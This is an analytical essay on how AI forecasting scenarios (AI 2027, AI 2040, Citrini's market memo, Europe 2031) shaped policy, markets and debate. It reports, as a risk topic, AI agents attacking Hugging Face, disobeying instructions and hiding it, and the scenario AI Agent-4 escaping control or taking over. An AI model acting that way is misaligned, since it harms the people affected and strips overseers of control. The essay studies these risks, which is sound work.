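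Some informed readers were unconvinced. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet the team that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, and the bet is due to be settled in April 2028. Those odds favor him only if *AI 2027* has less than a one-in-nine chance of being at least as accurate as the earlier scenario.

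Several critics disputed the scenario's speed more than its account of the danger. AI 2027 estimated that researchers would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without help from AI, and that AI would cut this to about a year. Steve Newman, a software engineer, replied that almost every part of the research would have to speed up enormously. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and the other 5% went no faster, the century of research would still take five years.

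The team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, none of the work requires people. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, but AI might compensate by choosing experiments better. The dispute affects whether a scenario could be a final warning, because five years would leave much more time than one for real incidents to alarm people.

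### How to tell whether a story caused a decision

A government may act soon after a scenario comes out for reasons that have nothing to do with the scenario. Three kinds of evidence would help to show that it made a difference:

- The decision-maker, or someone who was in the room, says that the story influenced the decision.
- The decision-maker starts asking questions or changes position soon after reading the story, before other events could explain the change.
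- Ideas or wording distinctive to the story appear in a memo, speech or bill.

*WarGames* does well on the first two because Reagan asked his question within days of seeing the film, though real hackers later added to the pressure.

Similarities between a bill and *AI 2027* are stronger evidence of influence when they would be unlikely otherwise. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the scenario shaped a certain bill. If the bill contains a phrase that is twice as likely to appear in bills the scenario shaped as in other bills, the chance rises to about 18%. A feature 50 times as likely to appear would raise it to about 85%. The word "superintelligence" is weak evidence because AI companies and their critics both use it. A provision creating a committee of executives and officials to vote on whether a company may keep using a model would be much stronger evidence.

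### Vice President Vance

The scenario's most powerful known reader is JD Vance. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Ross Douthat in an interview published on 21 May as The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), adding that he had not listened to the podcast. Vance did not name the paper or its writer, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Douthat had just referred to his previous guest's prophecies of "imminent AI-driven doom", and that guest was Kokotajlo, whose conversation with him had come out six days earlier as Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

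Vance had just listed his worries about AI. Teenagers might prefer chatbots to other people, bank accounts might no longer be secure, and AI might disrupt communications in space. He did not mention AI pursuing goals of its own. He was fairly optimistic about jobs. He said the United States has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and that AI might let truck drivers get more sleep. Douthat pointed out that this implied slow change compared with current predictions, and Vance agreed. Vance had read the scenario, but he does not seem to have accepted its central forecast of very rapid change.

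Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He explained that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also said that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

The interview can't show that Vance changed his mind, because almost nothing is known about what he previously thought about an AI escaping human control. His answer could still be seen as a success, since American officials usually treat a new technology as a contest with China and he could have dismissed a pause outright. But Douthat suggested the pause, and Vance doubted it for the same reason the committee in the race ending keeps using Agent-4. He may have held that view before he opened the scenario.

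Vance's own account is therefore strong evidence that he read *AI 2027*, but he did not credit it with any decision, and nobody has traced a change of policy to it. His later comments were about different dangers. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person, while the administration continued to favour deregulation and new data centres. His unease is closer to his worry about teenagers and chatbots than to anything in the scenario's plot.

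### Congress

In 2025, some members of Congress were also asking about the dangers described in *AI 2027*. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes a House hearing at which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the strategic surprises that could follow if AI automated AI research. Automated AI research drives the plot of *AI 2027*, but Aschenbrenner had emphasized the same idea in *Situational Awareness* the year before. At the same hearing, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, warned of a "rogue AI army" and illustrated it with a clip from *The Matrix*, a 1999 film his audience already knew.

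No bill appears to cite *AI 2027*. The best evidence of access to lawmakers is Kokotajlo's appearance as one of five witnesses before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The hearing was about attacks by AI agents, not *AI 2027*, as shown by the title of its page, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation into how OpenAI handled its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

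In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Hawley explained why he was acting, citing "new, disturbing evidence" about the breach, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes another passage, in which he wrote that more experts were warning about existential risks and mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had done so that week. Hawley himself therefore attributed his action to a real incident and to warnings from inside the companies.

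Kokotajlo's five-minute opening statement (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) never mentions *AI 2027* by name. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. That background was good reason to call him to a hearing about OpenAI, whether or not he had written a famous scenario. The scenario probably made him better known to the senators' staff, but the attack on Hugging Face led to the hearing, so *AI 2027* at most helped him get one of the five witness seats.

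The senators did hear the scenario's argument, however. Kokotajlo told them that about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that a company which automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. Swarms of that size would roughly match the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. People who now manage AI systems would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI. If agents then pursued the wrong goals, he feared, people might not notice until too late. In 2026 he could start from a case the senators already knew about and use the scenario's reasoning to explain where it might lead, whereas in 2025 he had to ask readers to imagine AI agents disobeying their instructions and hiding it.

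The senators disagreed on how to respond. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the United States behind China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, much as Vance had told Douthat 16 months earlier. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unrestrained.

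Hawley wanted to make AI companies pay for the damage their agents do. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he used a hearing to promote upcoming legislation, a position that put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged that Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November election. Kokotajlo's organisation had used liability as an example of a policy that sounds sensible but can miss the main danger.

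### Testing a policy by telling its story

Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Project tried for some time to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than the two or three months available in the published slowdown ending, but could not make the international politics realistic. The published ending relies on luck. The AI risk writer Wei Dai also asked why Agent-4, which would probably know that its makers had caught it, would let them cut off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested some possible answers, such as Agent-4 being poor at office politics, but accepted that readers might take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

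AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* later proposed the same exercise for other people's policies. Anyone proposing a policy would write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interests. If the story is hard to write, the proposal probably has a weakness. The table gives some of the team's examples.

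| Proposal | Problem that a detailed story brings out |
|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many countries | Supporters may not have decided what this would involve |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AGI | AGI may soon be able to do the new jobs as well |
| Beat China to AGI | It is unclear what the United States would do with a lead of a year |
| Agree a pause with China | Each side has reasons to cheat, and much of the technology for checking does not exist |
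| Make AI companies liable for harm | The threat of a lawsuit may not affect the most dangerous decision |

For the liability example, the team imagines that Congress passed a law in 2026 making AI companies pay for any harm their models cause, even if they took care. It then applies this law to the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4, and perhaps lose control of it, or shut it down and give up its lead to China. The law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier in the story, but it does little to change this choice, because nobody would be left to enforce it after an AI takeover.

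The economist Robin Hanson had already made a case for liability that partly answers this. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that for every way an AI could take over the world, there are probably many more ways it could try and fail. A law could make the AI's owner pay for these near misses, and pay more the closer the AI came to causing disaster. Companies would then have a reason to prevent near misses, and the same precautions would make a real takeover less likely.

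The liability example shows that liability can't settle the final crisis, but it is less damaging than it looks. Hanson's law would take effect long before the committee votes on Agent-4, and a company that had been paying for near misses might never have built Agent-4 in the same way. But the near misses in *AI 2027* happen inside OpenBrain and hurt no outsider, so nobody would sue. Somebody would have to find out about them, which is one reason to combine liability with disclosure rules. Hawley's proposal suits the attack on Hugging Face much better than it suits Agent-4, because that near miss had an outside victim.

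A policy can therefore pass or fail depending on which story people test it against. The team accepts this, and also that a policy can be worthwhile even if it solves only part of the problem. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should ask for but which isn't enough to win the contract. The team also lists the method's drawbacks: busy officials may not have time to read a story, readers may argue about unimportant details, and writers may become too attached to the future they have described in most detail.

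### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do what the group thinks they should. It begins from the claim that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years and have no adequate plan for controlling it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

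The agreement depends on a requirement that companies publish all their AI research, so that other countries can see what they are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which prevents any one company from gaining a decisive advantage. The countries also accept what the team calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but has computing power as the target.

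In the launch post, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for". They do not expect governments to adopt it, but the rest of the story is their prediction of what would happen if governments did.

The team found a missing step in their plan by writing it as a story. A list of recommendations could have left out the step without anyone noticing. They wanted the two countries to agree a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying. They went back and added an urgent programme to develop the technology for checking, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

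People who already follow AI policy took *AI 2040* seriously. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, invited Kokotajlo back onto its podcast Scaling Laws to defend the openness proposal. One reader of the launch post praised the detail but thought the politics unrealistic. The plan seems to require American leaders to accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and can't be separated from relations with China, while most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies. Leaders who believed the danger was that great would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands, and a candidate could easily promise nationalisation.

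A commenter on the post about scenario scrutiny made the related criticism that every scenario relies on assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who will obey without being forced to. A policy can fail if nobody has the authority to order a pause or inspect a laboratory, even when each step of the story looks sensible.

### Whether the plan gives readers something to do

*AI 2027* frightened readers without offering most of them a useful action, and research on fear suggests that this weakens a warning. *AI 2040* describes an action that might work, but only the leaders of two countries could take it. Ordinary readers can vote or write to a politician, as they already could in 2025. Researchers could test whether the plan helps by giving some people *AI 2027* alone and others both scenarios, then comparing how many in each group contact their representatives.

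Legislators have more to gain from *AI 2040*. Vance, Peters and Ernst all doubted that America could slow down while China raced ahead, and the scenario is largely an attempt to answer that doubt. A senator who has read it can at least argue about how to verify an agreement. But Peters and Ernst raised the objection nearly three months after the scenario came out, while one of its writers sat in front of them.

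Kokotajlo asked the senators for less than his scenario recommends. He wanted more openness from AI companies and complained that the evaluation group METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with only six days on site. He also wanted the government to push companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use about half of theirs this way, and he suggested 10% as an example.

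Congress could act on both requests without waiting for China, so they are more feasible than an international agreement. But Ernst's objection would apply to the cut in computing power, because his opening statement did not explain what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. Greater openness is easier to defend because it would help whether or not China followed.

Kokotajlo told the senators that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating their research by the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the two governments do not reach their agreement until 2029. If he is right, the technology the plan is meant to slow down has about an even chance of existing before the agreement does. Work on verification has to start before the agreement, and a legislature could fund it now without first persuading the Chinese government.

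## Scenarios, hype and the race to build AI

A scenario can leave the world in more danger if it persuades powerful readers to build AI faster. Critics made this complaint about *AI 2027* in 2025. Two scenarios from 2026 provide better evidence, because people visibly reacted to them within days.

### Fear as advertising

AI companies need enormous sums from investors. A story in which AGI is two years away makes the investment look sensible even if the story ends in human extinction, because an AI that can take over the world could presumably do a lot of profitable work first. In a November 2025 post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated his earlier judgement that such stories are "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". In his view, outsiders with a talent for science fiction draw attention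 away from the flaws in the companies' claims, and so give more power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI.

Marcus also wrote that many of the story's talking points had caught on in Washington, and that the podcasts officials listen to had embraced it and refused to let him reply. He claimed that the United States had built its entire national AI policy around the idea that AGI was near.

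Marcus's evidence for this is thin. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo pushed back his dates. Krishnan may have taken the scenario seriously, but his anger doesn't show that it influenced any policy. Marcus also named no investor who put money into AI because of the scenario, and AI companies were already raising huge sums. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round three days before *AI 2027* came out.

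The argument also depends on the scenario being exaggerated. Anyone who honestly warns about a powerful technology also tells investors that it is powerful. If AI is as capable as it is in the scenario, keeping quiet to avoid helping the companies would leave everyone else uninformed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deny that they want to hype AI. In a footnote to the scenario, they say that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, and that they "emphatically are not doing this". Kokotajlo had also resigned from OpenAI, which makes him an unlikely promoter. But neither point fully answers Marcus. A story can help a company whatever its writers intended, and someone who leaves a company over its behaviour can still share its view of how close AGI is. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the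 science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

### The rival in the plot

For most of *AI 2027*, an American company races a Chinese one. Another critic thought this thriller plot overwhelmed the safety message for readers who did not already care about AI safety. If the critic is right, Alexander's rewriting, which probably won the scenario much of its audience, made the problem worse.

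The critic added that the Chinese AI in the story is always misaligned, while the American one has a chance of being safe. Making AI safe and beating China therefore look like the same task. Even the slowdown ending might appeal to an executive at a leading AI company, because the president shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

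The critic's main evidence was Vance's answer to Douthat about a pause. The critic concluded that if the story was meant to make the White House more willing to consider a pause, it had failed completely. But Vance may have made up his mind before he read the story.

A defender of the scenario replied that whether superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it first, and that the Chinese company would probably have built a misaligned AI as well. The race ending supports this reading, but for readers who stop after Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027, the lesson is that the United States needs better security and a bigger lead.

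### Only one AI gets stronger

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more worried about the scenario's assumptions. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that it gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. Yet the scenario also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thought that a world with such medicine would be much better protected against the biological weapons in the race ending.

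His rough figures show how several modest defences could combine. Better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect an infection within hours by a further factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by another 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, and an 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8. An outbreak dies out when each case causes less than one new case.

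These defences would not have to work perfectly. An AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it expected the attack to fail in part. Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find bugs before releasing a program, and people could have a personal AI that warned them when another AI was manipulating them.

The assumption affects what readers think they should do. If nobody can resist the strongest AI, the best plan is for a well-meaning group to build it first. Buterin feared that this reasoning would lead people to help a single "AI hegemon" win the race, and that they would have no defence if it turned out to be misaligned. He especially worried about a hegemon closely tied to the military. He supported slowing down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and wanted AI companies to be more open. He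 also wanted to spread AI capabilities widely enough that no one got far ahead.

But Buterin's defences need someone independent to run them. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs are already working together by 2030, so the second-strongest AI would not protect anyone. Buterin accepted that his plan would fail if the leading AI controlled every police force, could hack every defence at once, or could convince people not to defend themselves. He gave good reasons to think that the massacre in *AI 2027* is avoidable, but did not show that people would avoid it. Kokotajlo's team later moved somewhat closer to his position with the openness requirement in *AI 2040*.

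### A memo from June 2028

None of these critics could point to a decision that *AI 2027* had clearly pushed in the wrong direction. The next famous scenario seemed to have an effect within a day. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, who founded the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor.

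They wrote it as a memo to investors from June 2028. By then American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. Nobody has lost control of AI. The trouble is that AI works very well, and Citrini (2026) describes a loop "with no natural brake":

1. AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office workers.
2. The companies spend part of the savings on more AI.
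3. The workers spend less, which hurts businesses that sell to consumers.
4. Those businesses protect their profits by replacing more workers with AI.

A recession would not stop companies from buying AI. Companies under pressure to cut costs would buy more of it, because replacing staff with AI can reduce their total costs. For example, a company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI might switch to spending $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI spending would quadruple, but its total costs would fall from $105 million to $90 million.

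The damage then spreads to the financial system. The richest tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so layoffs among well-paid professionals do unusual harm. Software companies default on loans whose repayment depended on customers renewing their subscriptions. Life insurers had funded some of those loans with ordinary households' savings.

### What happened the next day

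On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 822 points. Software shares lost more than 4% and banks had their worst day since April 2025, according to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, which is based on Bloomberg's reporting.

But that Saturday, President Trump had announced that he would raise a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* for the Associated Press, attributed the day's losses to the tariffs and general fears about AI, without mentioning Citrini. Choe also linked losses across the cybersecurity industry, including a 9.8% fall at CrowdStrike, to Anthropic's release of a tool that finds security flaws in software. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, blamed the tariffs, new features in Anthropic's programming product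 and Citrini's essay.

The timing doesn't separate these causes, because investors knew about both the tariffs and the essay before trading began. The pattern of losses is more useful for telling them apart. Fahrutdinov reports that shares in the delivery company DoorDash and the payments company American Express fell sharply. Citrini's essay named both, and a tool for checking software is not an obvious reason to sell either. Sosnick (2026) wrote that day in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 rose briefly after opening, before AI fears hit software companies and spread to financial ones, and that people were naming the essay as the immediate cause.

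The essay therefore probably caused some of the losses, though nobody can say how much. Fortune (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which called it "one of the factors" behind the Dow's fall, and the *Financial Times*, which said an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

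The reaction surprised van Geelen, who told Bloomberg that he would not have made the essay free if he had expected it to move share prices. He thought it had given investors a worst case to attach to worries they already had. Eleven days before it came out, his firm had similarly observed that software companies' shares were so expensive that they could fall without AI harming the companies' business: "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them".

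### What the label achieved

Citrini called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, and hoped it would leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, warned that the story could still be taken as fact as it passed from phone to phone. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. Historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the comparison may also be a warning about how easily people overstate a story's effect.

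Investors did not have to misunderstand the label to sell, however. Suppose that they had ignored the possibility of a 38% crash, and that after reading the essay they gave it a probability p. Share prices should then fall by about

p × 38%

A 1% fall requires p to be only about 2.6%. Van Geelen seems to have thought the scenario more likely. A summary of his interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), gives his estimate as 10–15%. Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors treated the scenario as much less likely than he did.

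The label can be accurate and still not calm readers, because even if the story probably won't come true, a small chance of a very large loss is a good reason to act. The label does more to protect the writers, since they have made no prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Mike Pearl, who wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, doubts that such labels work. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, he recalls telling his readers not to base decisions on what he wrote. They still told him he had scared them, and some asked for advice. He considers speculative fiction a cheat, because the writer chooses a terrible ending and then invents only the steps that lead to it.

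That criticism does not fit *AI 2027*, whose writers did not choose the ending in advance. Pearl's point about readers is harder to dismiss. He also accepts that a story can clear "mental fog" when people talk about a possibility without thinking through how it would happen.

### Experts answered the story as if it were a forecast

Two days after the essay came out, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sets out its main arguments:

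- Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable.
- New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the technology itself improves fast.
- Replacing office workers would require far more computing power. The extra demand would raise its price, and companies would stop replacing people once AI cost more than they did.
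- Cheaper production lowers prices, which lets consumers buy more. The owners of AI would also spend, invest or pay tax on their profits, so the money would not disappear.

The point about computing costs is the most damaging, because those costs would act as the brake that Citrini said was missing. The job figures are weaker evidence, since they describe early 2026 and the worst of the scenario comes in 2027 and 2028. The argument about profits shows that total spending need not collapse, but it doesn't show that people who lose their jobs would get any of the money. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated.

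This exchange is a point in favour of scenarios. Citrini set out a chain of causes in enough detail for economists to say which step they thought would fail. They did so within days, but investors had already sold by then. Anyone who read both documents would have understood the risk better than someone who had read neither.

It is also strange for a warning to lead people to sell shares. Selling protects the seller, but it passes the risk to the buyer and leaves workers and lenders in the same danger. The story also gives readers a reason to invest in AI. In it, the chipmaker Nvidia still reports record revenues while the rest of the economy shrinks, and Citrini's own portfolio included Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fahrutdinov reports that the firm had not bet against DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all named in the essay, so it did not profit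 from their fall in that way. But a reader who believed the story could reasonably have sold software shares and bought chipmakers, which would support Marcus's argument that frightening stories help to pay for AI.

### *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, published on 11 June 2026, tells its readers what to do, whereas Citrini left its readers to work that out for themselves. Like Citrini, it says that it is not a prediction, and it calls itself a work of "disciplined imagination". Its eight writers included AI researchers, investors and people from think tanks. Some had helped to shape European AI law or had worked on national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands. They credit the writer Tom Chivers with turning a dry scenario into an engaging story.

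The main character, Caroline, works for the European Commission and can't get her superiors to take AI seriously. At the start, Europe has 5% of the world's computing power for AI and the United States has 80%. Then its position gets steadily worse:

- In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-source model to attack organisations with ransomware. Those that switched to weaker European AI suffer most.
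- In 2029 a shortage of computing power leads the United States to ration its best AI by country, and American cloud companies halve most European countries' share.
- In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories.
- In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips.

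The writers mainly recommend building tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, using special economic zones and much faster permits. Because Europe can't do this alone, they want it to work with American companies, provided that Europe is guaranteed access to the best AI and European law applies to the sites. They also recommend an alliance with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and better support for workers who lose their jobs.

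Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Europe 2031 scenario, said it aimed to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that within two weeks the scenario had become the talk of Brussels technology circles. Gizmodo cites a *Guardian* report that members of the European Parliament had read it and it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats.

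### A forecast that came true too soon

The scenario's timing was also lucky. Soon after it was published, the American government told Anthropic to stop foreigners, and anyone outside the United States, from using its latest model, Fable. Schaefer says this happened two days after publication, while Jo Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a response to the scenario, says one. Its writers had not expected Europe to lose access to leading models until 2029.

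This made the story look prophetic, and Caudron thinks the timing helped it spread. But it is only modest evidence that the writers can predict events. In their story, Europe loses access because computing power runs short, whereas the real cause was a government order about one company's model. They had also described, as recent history, an American order that let Washington choose which partners got new models first, so a tighter restriction was a natural next step. The real order did show that the United States was willing to cut Europe off, and the argument for European data centres depends heavily on that.

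It is harder to find a decision that *Europe 2031* caused. A week before it came out, the Commission had already proposed tripling Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and speeding up permits. Juijn welcomed the focus on permits but called the plan "too little, too late". The Commission estimated the expansion would cost €200 billion by 2036, and he said the big American cloud companies spent as much in a single quarter of 2026. The scenario clearly won attention and seems to have won support. If the Commission's proposal becomes a more ambitious law, the scenario may deserve some of the credit for strengthening a plan that already existed.

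### Faster towards what?

Its writers would consider it a success if Europe built faster. They acknowledged that people could lose control of AI or use it to make biological weapons, but they wrote only about European sovereignty because, they explained, Europe "must preserve its agency before it can do anything else". Juijn gave the example of the European Union's AI Act, which relies on American companies wanting European customers. If computing power becomes scarce, those companies could sell all of it elsewhere and ignore European safety rules. On this view, Europe can't make AI safer until it has something that other countries need.

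Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American approach because of the consequences for safety. He also thought the writers had ignored Europe's successes, such as its code of practice for large AI models. Schaefer notes that the writers make their argument about safety only in a list of frequently asked questions, where few of the readers frightened by the story are likely to look.

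Other critics doubt that the plan would make Europe more independent. Caudron points out that American law applies to American companies wherever their computers are, so a guarantee of access could be worthless. Building more on American technology would also make Europe more dependent on the United States. He would rather Europe concentrated on using AI well, since most companies and governments don't need the most powerful models. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe says that spending public money on such partnerships would create a false sense of security. He would prefer to see investment in Europe's existing strengths, such as chipmaking machines.

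Juijn replied that few European companies can build data centres on the necessary scale. In the worst case, he said, Europe could cut off the electricity to American data centres on its soil. The threat would give Europe some bargaining power, but if Europe carried it out, it would also lose the computing power it had built the data centres to secure.

Sarah Weiler (2026), in a response also titled *Europe 2031*, complained that the case for data centres rests on assumptions the story never states. A reader following Caroline's career may not ask whether domestic computing power protects a country from pressure.

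The plan's effect on the danger from misaligned AI is uncertain. If American companies would otherwise have built the same data centres in Texas, moving them to Europe mainly changes who can switch them off. If permits and electricity limit construction, faster European permits increase the total built, and the companies closest to superintelligence get more computing power. The plan could still reduce the danger if Europe used its new influence to demand safer models or to mediate between the United States and China, as the writers hope. But Europe would grant the permits first, and the plan doesn't commit it to doing either.

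### What decides the direction

These scenarios had different effects largely because they gave readers different things to fear and different things to do.

| Scenario | Threat in the story | Remedy a reader can see | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AI and a Chinese rival | Slow down, or stay ahead | Depends on which threat the reader fears more |
| Citrini's essay | AI that replaces office workers | Sell the shares most at risk | Protects investors, not workers |
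| *Europe 2031* | American and Chinese power | Data centres and faster permits | Build faster |
| *AI 2040* | A race that nobody controls | An agreement that both sides can check | Slow down |

*Europe 2031* presents other countries' control of AI as the danger, which makes having more AI at home an obvious answer, and the Commission had a proposal ready. Misaligned AI appears only in the background, so nothing in the plot makes building faster look risky.

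*AI 2027* describes two threats with opposite remedies, and making a reader more afraid of both may not help. Suppose a president thinks that racing carries a 5% chance of losing control of AI, that pausing carries a 20% chance of China dominating the world, and that losing control would be three times as bad. The expected harm is 3 × 5 = 15 for racing and 20 for pausing, so the president races. Now suppose a gripping story doubles both of the president's estimates. The expected harms become 30 and 40, so the president is more afraid of AI than before, but the advantage of racing has doubled from 5 points to 10.

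The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever a story raises both fears in proportion. To change the president's mind, a story would have to raise the fear of losing control more than the fear of China, or describe a way to slow down without letting China win. *AI 2040* tries to describe such a way. The plan for checking that China complies is therefore as important to the warning as the frightening part.

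## What happens to trust when a scenario's date looks wrong

In November 2025, some readers of *AI 2027* decided that its forecast had failed because Kokotajlo, its lead writer, now expected AGI around 2030. The year 2027 was still 13 months away. A year later, he and his team again thought that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. This shows that a dated warning can lose credibility before its date arrives, for reasons that have little to do with whether it was right.

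### How the writers' forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median was 2028, and he gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and admitted in it that the team had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change".

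The table shows the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, as listed in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

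Lifland co-wrote the scenario but never expected AGI in 2027. He and Kokotajlo had both made much larger changes to their forecasts before. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2070, and in early 2020 it was about 2050. In 2021, Lifland's was 2060.

In 2026 the team's forecasts moved back towards earlier dates, but they were often for other milestones that are easy to confuse with AGI. One is the Automated Coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. AI systems were managing longer programming tasks sooner than the team had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task they could handle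 was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5.

Automating all of AI research is harder than automating the coding, because research also involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. When Kokotajlo testified to the Senate in September, he gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. That estimate can't be compared directly with his 2030 median for AGI, because AGI covers nearly all mental work and is harder still.

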